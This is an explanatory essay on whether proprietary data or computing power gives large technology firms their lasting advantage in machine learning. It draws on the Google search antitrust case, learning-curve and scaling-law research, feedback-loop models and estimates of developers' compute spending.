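# Data or compute: what gives large firms their advantage in machine learning

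## The question and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. This requires data, which supplies the examples, and computing power, or compute. A few large technology firms have far more of both than their rivals. Economists, investors and regulators disagree about which of the two keeps those firms ahead, and some doubt that either does so for long. The answer matters to competition authorities, which can order a firm to share its data, and to anyone thinking of entering a market where a large firm is already established.

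Search engines illustrate the disagreement. Google trains one of its ranking systems on 13 months of its users' queries and clicks. Bing, Microsoft's rival search engine, needs more than 17 years to gather as much, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), which was choosing remedies after ruling that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. A startup that wanted to compete with Google would have no users and therefore no clicks, but it could rent chips by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price of a newest-generation GPU, the kind of chip used for most machine-learning work, at $5.45 an hour in November 2026.

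An investor who believes that large firms' advantage comes from data would probably turn the startup away, because renting hardware would not get it billions of real clicks. One who believes the advantage comes from computing power would ask how many chips the startup can pay for, since a big enough model trained on the public web might understand queries so well that it needs few clicks. One who thinks neither advantage lasts might back the startup, expecting good methods to spread and Google's lead to shrink.

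### Data, compute and algorithms

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the model, measures how wrong its outputs are, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. This takes three inputs. Data are the examples, such as labelled photographs, recorded speech, web pages or a shop's past sales. Data are proprietary when one firm holds them and its rivals cannot easily get them. Compute is the computing work that goes into training, testing and running models, and the chips that do it. Engineers count training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The third input is algorithms, meaning the designs of models and the procedures for training them, along with the people who devise them.

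The inputs are hard to separate because the value of each depends on the others. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) describes how researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu trained speech recognisers of different sizes on increasing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours, while one with 87 million kept improving well past that point. Beyond those points, benefiting from more data required a larger model, which takes more compute to train.

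The amount of compute a developer needs also depends on its data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* as any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If a cleaner dataset lets a developer match last year's model with a quarter of the training compute, the dataset's compute multiplier is four, as if the developer had four times as many chips. Better data can also be mistaken for a better algorithm, and Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress was improvement in data.

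Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, use data and compute at several stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller collections so that it answers questions, solves mathematical problems or writes code. Customers then send the model requests. Answering each request takes compute, and the request can become new data.

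A single figure for a firm's compute can be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. AI developers use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and a firm with more chips can try more ideas before a final training run.

### What an input needs in order to decide the outcome

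Much of the argument about data comes from people using the word "decisive" in different ways. Research on business strategy offers a stricter standard. *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2017) uses four tests from a 1991 article by the management scholar Jay Barney. A resource protects a firm from its rivals only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. The paper, which a computer industry association funded, concludes that large datasets usually do not meet this standard. The tests do not depend on that conclusion, and they apply to chips as well as to data.

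An input is decisive if more of it makes the product better in a way that customers care about, few firms have it, no other input can do its job, and rivals cannot buy or copy it. Google's click-and-query data, its record of what users typed and which results they chose, meets the first two conditions fairly easily. It is less clear whether another input could replace it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that RankEmbed, a newer Google ranking model, gives better results than earlier models although Google trains it on a hundredth as much data. A better algorithm replaced most of the data in that case, but not all of it, since RankEmbed still learns from some clicks.

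Whether rivals can copy a firm's data depends partly on the law. From January 2027, a European Commission decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that offer search (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google has appealed (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). The American court ordered Google to share some of its click data, and that order is also under appeal. Rivals may therefore be able to pay a regulated price in 2027 for data that they could not copy in 2025.

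By contrast, anyone with a credit card can rent compute, but renting gets harder when everyone wants the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs in spring 2026, with a 40% rise in the rental price of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In Sarı's index, the median price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise may come from a changing mix of chips, because each median covers whatever providers listed that month. Still, a startup that can use old chips faces a very different market from one that needs the latest.

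Investors use "moat" to mean an advantage that rivals cannot erase by spending or copying within a few years. *Is knowledge power?* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, argues that if data loses its value quickly, the firm that is ahead cannot turn it into a lasting lead.

### Driving progress and giving an advantage

An input can be very important to the whole field without giving any firm an advantage. For example, language models could not exist in their present form without public web text, but every serious developer has it.

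The same goes for a clever method that everyone adopts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from the fact that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent together. If a new training method doubles what each chip can do, a firm with ten units of compute has the equivalent of twenty, and a firm with one has the equivalent of two. Both build better models, but the tenfold gap remains. A method closes the gap only if it helps the firm with less compute more.

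Algorithms tend to spread quickly between developers, which is why the dispute is mostly about data and compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months.

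Data can also give a firm an advantage without advancing machine learning in general. For example, a bank's records of which borrowers repaid may let it price loans better than other banks. Estimates of how much AI progress came from compute or data are therefore not enough to predict which firm will win a given market.

### Applied products and general-purpose models

Firms compete in two areas of machine learning. Some build applied products for a single task, such as ranking search results or forecasting how much milk a shop will sell. A much smaller group builds general-purpose models that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how upstream developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply models that downstream firms adapt for customers. Cursor, a programming tool, combines models from several developers with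 its own instructions and tools. The firm behind such a product pays for compute largely through the developers' prices, and it can keep parts of its own data-processing and testing systems when it changes supplier.

Google competes in both search and generative AI, and the same data does not seem to help it equally in each. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called user-interaction data the "bread and butter" of Google's advantage of scale in search, but could not find a comparable effect in generative AI. Google considered pretraining its Gemini models on click-and-query data and decided that the benefits were not worth the cost. Its competitors apparently do not use such data for pretraining either. The court also saw no distinct lead in factual accuracy for the Gemini app over other chatbots. The evidence dates from a hearing in the spring of 2025 and is incomplete,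 because the plaintiffs never established how much search data goes into post-training. Still, it shows that the answer for applied products may not hold for general-purpose models.

According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI has a similarly mixed effect on the wider economy, raising barriers to entry in some industries and lowering them in others.

### The learning curve

How much a rival loses by having less data depends on how quickly a model's error falls as the data grows. A learning curve is the relation between the two. Researchers often write it as

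error = floor + c × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training examples. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes. Some of it comes from chance in the task (two people who type the same words may want different pages) and some from wrong labels in the data. Everything above the floor is the reducible error. The constant c sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls.

If b = 0.3, ten times the data halves the reducible error, because 10^−0.3 is almost exactly one half. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Suppose a startup has a reducible error of 2% and the incumbent, with ten times the data, has 1%. If the task has no floor, the incumbent's product makes half as many mistakes. If the floor is 4%, the total errors are 6% and 5%, so the incumbent's product makes one-sixth fewer mistakes. The gap is one percentage point in both cases. Whether customers would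 switch for it depends on how much a mistake harms them, and a wrong film recommendation does much less harm than a wrong turn by a driverless car.

Hestness and colleagues measured b for several tasks by training models on larger and larger subsets of the same dataset and picking the best model size for each subset. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

| Task | b | Reducible error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
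|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 74% | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.0936 | 81% | about 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.0656 | 86% | about 39,000 times as much |

The bottom two rows measure how well a model's predicted probabilities fit the text, not how many mistakes it makes, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The models are from 2017 and far smaller than current ones. None of the real tasks had reached its floor, so the experiments do not show where the floors are.

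Better algorithms lowered c in these tests but did not change b. Switching to a training procedure called Adam cut the character model's error by about 5% all along the curve. The curve is so flat that a rival would need roughly 70% more data to get the same gain without Adam. Scaling laws add model size and training compute to the formula, which extends this kind of trade-off to compute.

Rare cases partly explain the curve's shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyzes two simple settings. In the first, a model has to master K situations that are all equally common, and the share it has not yet mastered after D examples is e^(−D/K). With ten examples per situation, almost nothing remains to learn, so a firm with a hundred per situation gains almost nothing from the extra data. In the second, a few situations are common and a long tail of them is rare. The unmastered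 share then follows a power law, with an exponent that gets smaller as the tail gets heavier. More data always helps a little, because there are always situations the model has not seen.

Rare situations, such as an unusual search query or a dust storm for a driverless car, are the "edge cases" that Oxera gives as a common reason why data keeps its value. They help the incumbent up to a point, because the heavy tail of rare cases keeps extra data useful without end but also makes each tenfold increase worth less than the last.

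The formula is only a good first guess. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the research and found no single model that fits all learning curves. In some cases, performance gets worse for a while as the data grows.

### Three positions

People who think proprietary data gives large firms their advantage point out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer ready-made machine-learning software, so competitors can use the same tools. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Machine Learning Race Is Really a Data Race* told managers that a firm will find nothing new in data its competitors also have. Many also cite the data feedback loop, in which more users give a firm more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users.

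People who think compute gives large firms their advantage look mainly at general-purpose models. Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or using distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. It judged that distillation shrinks the gap several-fold, but that all three together probably do not close it.

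The third position is that neither data nor compute gives a lasting advantage. Its supporters can point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Those who think the advantage comes from compute can read the same gap as a lead that the richest firms keep renewing.

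The data position holds only if more data still noticeably reduces error at the dataset sizes incumbents have already reached, and if rivals cannot buy, copy or simulate equivalent data. The compute position holds only if chips stay scarce and new methods help rich firms at least as much as poor ones. The third position holds only if methods and data leak faster than the leaders can pull away. Its supporters also have to say how short a lead must be before it stops mattering, since four months may matter little to a hospital choosing software but a great deal to a developer whose customers can change models in an afternoon.

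## The case that proprietary data decides

People who think proprietary data decides the outcome usually argue by elimination. Researchers publish their algorithms, often with the code, so a good method soon reaches every competitor, and anyone can rent compute. But nobody outside a firm can download or rent its records of what its users did. So if two firms have the same methods and chips, the difference between their products must come from their data.

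Andrew Ng, who had started the Google Brain research team and was then running AI at Baidu, made this argument to business executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). He estimated that many leading teams could reproduce each other's software within one or two years, but that getting another firm's data was extremely hard. At about the same time, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz told startups that open-source libraries were making new algorithms public, which left access to proprietary data as the main long-term advantage. He thought Google's and Facebook's data put everyone else hopelessly behind in online advertising.

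Neither Tunguz nor Ng listed compute as scarce. Tunguz named algorithms and datasets as the two ingredients of machine learning. Ng said that a photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Training a model on that many does not take much computing. Their argument by elimination was sound for the products they had in mind, but it depended on compute staying cheap relative to everything else.

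Ng also listed talent as a scarce resource, because someone has to adapt open-source software to a firm's own data and business. In Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, a report on one of his talks, he calls talent the scarcest resource. The argument for data still holds if skilled people change employers easily, because a rival could then hire a firm's engineers without getting its data, such as a billion search queries.

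### Where the idea came from

The best early evidence came from a project to improve a grammar checker. Before deciding whether to spend their limited time on better algorithms, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research tested what happened when they gave existing ones far more text.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the task of choosing between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needs no hand labeling, because well-edited text already contains the right word, and a program can hide it and learn to put it back. Other researchers had trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four learning programs on larger and larger portions of it and tested them on a million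 words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

All four programs were still improving at a billion words. Increasing the text from a million words to a billion raised accuracy from 96.2% to 98.8% on "then" and "than", and from 81.8% to 90.2% on "among" and "between". This removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first pair and a little under half for the second, or 31% and 19% fewer errors for each tenfold increase in text. These rates are close to those Hestness and colleagues later measured for translation and for predicting text.

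The comparison between methods made the work famous. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, compared five programs and found that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best program trained on one million. One of the five did little more than count which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours. Trained on 10 million words, it beat all the others trained on one million. It was among the best when all five had a million words and the worst when they had a billion. More data beat a better method, but the method mattered again when all five had the same very large amount.

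Two further results complicate the case for sheer quantity. Banko and Brill tried to get extra labels without people by having ten classifiers label new text and keeping the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million, worse than with the original million correctly labelled words. They also examined a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, a nearby word that would have indicated the right choice had never appeared in training, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the clues the program used were not enough to determine the right word, so more text would not have helped.

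The billion words were ordinary published English, which another well-funded laboratory could also have collected. The experiment supports the claim that data can matter more than algorithms, but it does not test whether one firm can keep the benefit to itself. Compute was already a constraint, since one of the five programs could not handle more than 100 million words.

The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira generalized from results like these in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Speech recognition and translation had advanced further than apparently easier tasks, such as sorting documents by type. They attributed this to the enormous records of correct work that people leave when they transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes. Nobody routinely sorts documents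 by type, so researchers have to pay for labels.

This explanation favours firms that record their customers doing a task every day. But Halevy and colleagues also thought that for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering every distinction that people care about. They cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It worked badly with thousands of pictures and well with millions. If a task has a threshold like that, a second firm catches up once it crosses the threshold, even if the first has far more data. Google also gave away part of its own advantage in 2006 by releasing word counts from a trillion-word collection of web text.

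Ng later put less weight on how much data a company had. Fortune (2022) reported that he still thought data separated the companies that succeeded with AI from those that failed, but that he wanted them to prepare their data so carefully that they needed as little of it as possible. On this view, a small firm can have unusual data, and a tenfold lead in users is a smaller advantage.

### The data feedback loop

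Rivals might slowly wear down the advantage a firm gets from a stock of old data, but a data feedback loop is supposed to make that advantage grow. The firm records what users do, such as clicking on a search result or correcting a transcript, and retrains its model on those records. The improved product then gets more use from current users and attracts customers from rivals, which gives the firm more records.

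Ng taught this loop to his Stanford students, according to The Waiter's Pad (2018), a blog that summarised one of his talks. He expected a firm to eventually have enough data for a defensible business. According to Stanford's report, he added that some large companies launch products to collect data and make their money from a different product. Keystone's *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition* (2021) describes regulators applying the same reasoning to online platforms.

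Any step in the feedback loop can fail. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, the economist Hagiu (2024) considers naturally strong loops rare and names Google's search and maps and Spotify as examples. Their users reveal what they want just by using the product, and the learning is automatic. He lists furniture and credit scoring among the weak ones. A furniture maker rarely sees how people use a chair, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a loan was a mistake. Most firms also need people to clean data or ask users for feedback, which costs money. Tomasz Tunguz had made a similar exception for business software, which rarely improves with each new customer the way search does. He thought startups had a better chance of building proprietary data there, because no single firm already had most of it.

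Even when every step works, the loop can make a lead grow or shrink. Suppose firm A has a million users, firm B has 100,000, and each user leaves ten records a year, so A collects 10 million records a year and B collects one million. Suppose also that learning from the records can add at most $10 a month to the product's value for each user. In a market with steady learning, every million records adds 10 cents a month, up to 100 million records. In a market with an early plateau, every million adds $2 a month, up to five million records. The table shows the monthly value of learning to a user if no users switch firms.

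| End of year | Steady: A | Steady: B | A's lead | Plateau: A | Plateau: B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $2.70 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

Now suppose that people can switch, and that B's product is worth $2 a month more for reasons unrelated to data, such as a better design. With steady learning, B's users have no reason to leave until the third year. After that they move to A, which collects their records from then on, so A's lead widens faster than the table shows. With an early plateau, B risks losing its users at the start, when A is $8 ahead. If B can keep them for four years, perhaps by charging less, it catches up despite having only a tenth of A's data, and ends up with the better product.

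Real learning curves tend to fall between these cases. With the exponent of about 0.3 that the Baidu researchers measured for speech and images, A's tenfold lead keeps its reducible error at half of B's, but the gap in percentage points shrinks as both collect more data. If B's reducible error starts at 4% and A's at 2%, they fall to 1% and 0.5% once each firm has a hundred times as much data.

A half-point gap can still matter when mistakes are dangerous. Oxera gives the example of collision-warning systems for drivers, where going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes vastly more data but may be worth the most to customers.

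### Hagiu and Wright's model

The example kept prices fixed, but a firm that expects to gain from data can charge less today to get it. Hagiu and Wright, who also wrote the Oxera article, modeled this in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020). An incumbent, I, and an entrant, E, set prices in every period, and identical customers buy from whichever offers the better deal. The value of each product has a fixed part, s, and a part that comes from learning, f(N), where N is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the market.

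The entrant wins if its fixed advantage, s_E − s_I, is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of δ^t × [f_I(N_I + t) − f_E(N_E + t)]

Here δ is the value today of a dollar one period from now. The bracket compares what the two firms would have learned t periods from now if each served the whole market from today on. Δ is therefore an average of the incumbent's learning lead over all future periods, with more weight on near ones. Whichever firm wins the first period wins every later one, because it gains a period of learning that its rival misses.

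In the example, A's current lead is a poor guide to Δ, the amount by which B's product must be better in other respects to take the market. After five years of steady learning, A's data makes its product worth $4.50 a month more than B's. Whoever wins the whole market would collect 11 million records a year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, Δ is about $2.35, because B could sell at a loss at first and recover the money later. At 95 cents, Δ falls to about $1.37, since a more patient B puts more weight on the years after it has caught up. After one year with an early plateau, A's lead is $8.00 but Δ is only 80 cents.

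The model assumes that B can fund its losses and that everyone knows both learning curves. If a startup's investors lose patience after two years, the incumbent's advantage is larger than the formula implies.

Having served more customers helps a leader stay ahead in this model, but having more left to learn than its rival helps most. An entrant with less data can win if its learning curve is steeper or rises for longer, which a better algorithm could make possible. Hagiu and Wright also consider S-shaped curves, where data is almost useless until a firm has some minimum amount. If neither firm has reached that minimum, a new method that lowers it for both helps the leader, who gets there first. Once both firms are on the rising part of the curve, a method that brings the plateau closer helps the follower, because the leader's advantage lasts for less time.

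Across-user learning means that data from one customer improves the product for others, as when Google Maps uses every driver's speed to predict traffic. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person who supplied the data, as when a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. The condition for winning is the same in both cases, but within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a new thermostat would have to relearn their habits, and does nothing to attract a household that has never owned one. The winner also earns less from within-user learning, because customers who expect to be tied in want a lower price at the start.

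A firm's position is strongest when its product improves both from each user's own data and from the data of all its users. People's own history ties them to a product, so they care which product will improve most, and that depends on what everyone else chooses. If they expect others to stay with the incumbent, they have a reason to stay too, even when the incumbent's product and its rival's are both free.

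In the model, an entrant that expects a regulator to give it the incumbent's data soon has less reason to win customers with low prices now. This leaves customers worse off overall when the entrant has a better product but not quite enough of an advantage to win immediately. In most other cases, data sharing helps customers or makes no difference to them.

Hagiu and Wright do not think their model supports many investors' confidence in data. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they told managers that people usually "grossly overestimate" the advantage data confers.

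### The argument since 2025

Ng had been writing about supervised learning, in which every example needs a label, but a general-purpose model pretrained on web text can do many tasks with few labels or none. In the newer version of the argument, any firm can rent whichever model is currently best, and only its internal records and the data from its use of the model remain its own.

Microsoft is the largest company acting on this idea. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in March 2025 that models were becoming commodities. In 2026 he urged companies to build private learning systems on top of them, using their own tests to check whether a model is improving at their work and training it on their own data. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* reports that his test is whether a company can replace the underlying model and keep what it has learned.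 *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* quotes him describing how each improved piece of work produces better training data for the next. Microsoft wants to sell the platform for this, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* he describes a shared system on which every customer runs its own learning loop.

This loop differs from Google's. Most of the learning stays inside one company, where it makes staff or software more productive, and it attracts new customers only if they notice the difference. It resembles within-user learning, with the company as the user. Hagiu pointed out that a customised chatbot which improves as employees use it also makes it harder for the company to leave the chatbot's supplier. If the supplier keeps the usage logs, the company's own data ties it to the supplier, and the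 supplier benefits from the switching cost. Nadella himself warned at Davos in 2026 that a firm which cannot put its know-how into a model it controls is "leaking enterprise value" to a model company (quoted in Gray, *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty*).

The model developers want the same records. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, Tunguz (2026) advises them to resell other firms' models, control the interface that customers use, and learn from data showing which model handled which task. OpenAI has begun reselling open-weight models through a partner. Ten years earlier Tunguz had put proprietary data first, but he now says that the moat is distribution, meaning direct access to customers, and that data is one of the things distribution brings in.

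The evidence that models are interchangeable is mixed. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of large companies running three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. That could mean models are easy to swap, or that each is best at something different and companies need several. Tunguz reports that prices fell 41% from July 2026 while use grew 50%. But customers were also moving to smaller, cheaper models, so the fall in prices does not show that the most capable ones have become alike. Nadella seems less sure that models are interchangeable than he was in 2025. His 2026 post warned of a few AI systems taking all the economic returns, which could hardly happen if models were commodities.

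### What the position has to show

Applying this view to a particular market requires evidence that extra data still improves the incumbent's product enough for customers to pay more or switch. It also requires evidence that what the incumbent learns from one customer improves the product for others. Otherwise, the incumbent has loyal users but no advantage in winning new ones. The data must also suit the task. The technology analyst Benedict Evans objects that data collected for one task may be useless for another.

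The newer version of the argument holds only if the company keeps the records that its use of a rented model produces and can switch suppliers without losing much quality. Both versions also depend on a rival being able to rent enough compute, since otherwise two firms with equal data could still get very different results.

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a rival with comparable methods and chips loses customers because its product makes more mistakes, then wins some back after getting the incumbent's data. If the rival gets the data and still cannot catch up, something else was keeping the incumbent ahead.

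## The case that compute decides

The argument by elimination for data assumed that any competitor could get enough compute. That was reasonable for a photo tagger in 2016, but not for general-purpose models now. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. People who think compute decides the outcome therefore rule out the other inputs. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, which every developer can copy, and methods spread within months. On this view, the difference between two developers' models must come mostly from how much compute each can pay for.

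### Sutton's argument

The best-known version of the case is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. The cost of computing falls exponentially, he argued, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. With a fixed amount of computing, the main way to improve a program is to build human knowledge into it. That helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use the cheaper computing overtakes it.

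Sutton's first example was chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the result as "brute force". Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entries that built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

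Sutton's examples compare methods over decades, whereas the dispute here is about rival firms at one moment. Cheaper computing helps everyone, so a method that wins because computing gets cheaper could win in a university laboratory too. For his argument to apply to firms, a developer with ten times its rivals' compute must also get a noticeably better model from the same methods. His examples also differ in how much data they needed. Self-play creates its own training data, while modern speech recognisers, as Sutton acknowledged, learn from huge training sets.

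### Predicting performance from compute

Scaling laws estimate how much a model improves with extra compute. For language models, they predict the loss, an error that measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as a power law in model size, data and training compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train small models cheaply, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how a far more expensive run would perform before paying for it. They also recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the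 model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

Two years later a DeepMind team revised the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

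loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is from training on too little text. Training takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed number of FLOPs, doubling the model's parameters means halving the training tokens.

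The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. The model's size term is 0.074 and its data term is 0.179, so its loss is about 1.94. If the developer uses ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text, the loss falls by 0.040. If the developer instead makes both the model and the text about 3.2 times larger, the loss falls by 0.073.

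The published constants contain an error, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and could not reproduce the fit. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to the same starting model.

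| Use of ten times the compute | Fall in loss, published constants | Fall in loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Model ten times larger, same text | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Model and text each 3.2 times larger | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Same model, ten times the text | 0.085 | 0.048 |

The error overstated the value of text. The published constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. With either set, using all the extra compute for a larger model is the worst of the three choices.

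A fall of 0.053 in loss raises the probability of the right token by only about 5%, but small differences in loss can come with large differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles was about 0.08 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

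Chinchilla complicates the view that compute decides, since it beat a model trained with about as much compute by using that compute better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's was equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.75 for small models and 4 for the largest ones of the time. But Hoffmann's rule was public, and developers with ten times the compute could apply it as easily as anyone else.

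If a developer always splits its budget in the best way, the corrected constants imply that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and about 50 times the compute halves it. All else being equal, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would have a reducible loss about one and a half times as high.

### What the formula implies about data

Under the formula, compute cannot replace data. With the text fixed at a trillion tokens, the corrected data term stays at 0.085 however large the model gets. To use ten times the compute well, a developer needs about three times as much text.

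This makes data necessary without giving any firm an advantage. The formula treats all tokens alike and doesn't account for who owns them. If every developer can collect the same web pages, the one with more compute can reduce the data term further by training on more of them. Proprietary text would matter more if public text ran short, or if a model learned much more per token from a private collection. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that developers with higher-quality data should use fewer tokens per parameter, so the value of a token does vary.

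*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested Hoffmann and colleagues' rule and found that it holds up. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers now depart from it on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends so that each answer costs less.

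A model with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model half that size reaches the same loss if it trains on about 5.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 30% more compute, but running it takes roughly half as much for each token. For a firm with many customers, the compute saved in running the model soon exceeds the extra compute used in training. The smaller model also needs 2.6 times as much text, so under current practice developers need more data than Hoffmann's rule suggests.

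The formula also covers only pretraining. Developers now rely heavily on post-training to improve their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A lead in pretraining compute can therefore overstate or understate a developer's real lead.

### What the leading developers spend

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. The estimates cover compute used for research, training and serving customers.

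| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year and is growing fourfold annually. The table gives a wide range for Google's spending on its AI laboratory because outsiders cannot see how the company divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026.

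Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI have much less compute than the largest US firms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Part of this gap comes from US export controls on chips, which limit what Chinese firms can buy, whatever their budget.

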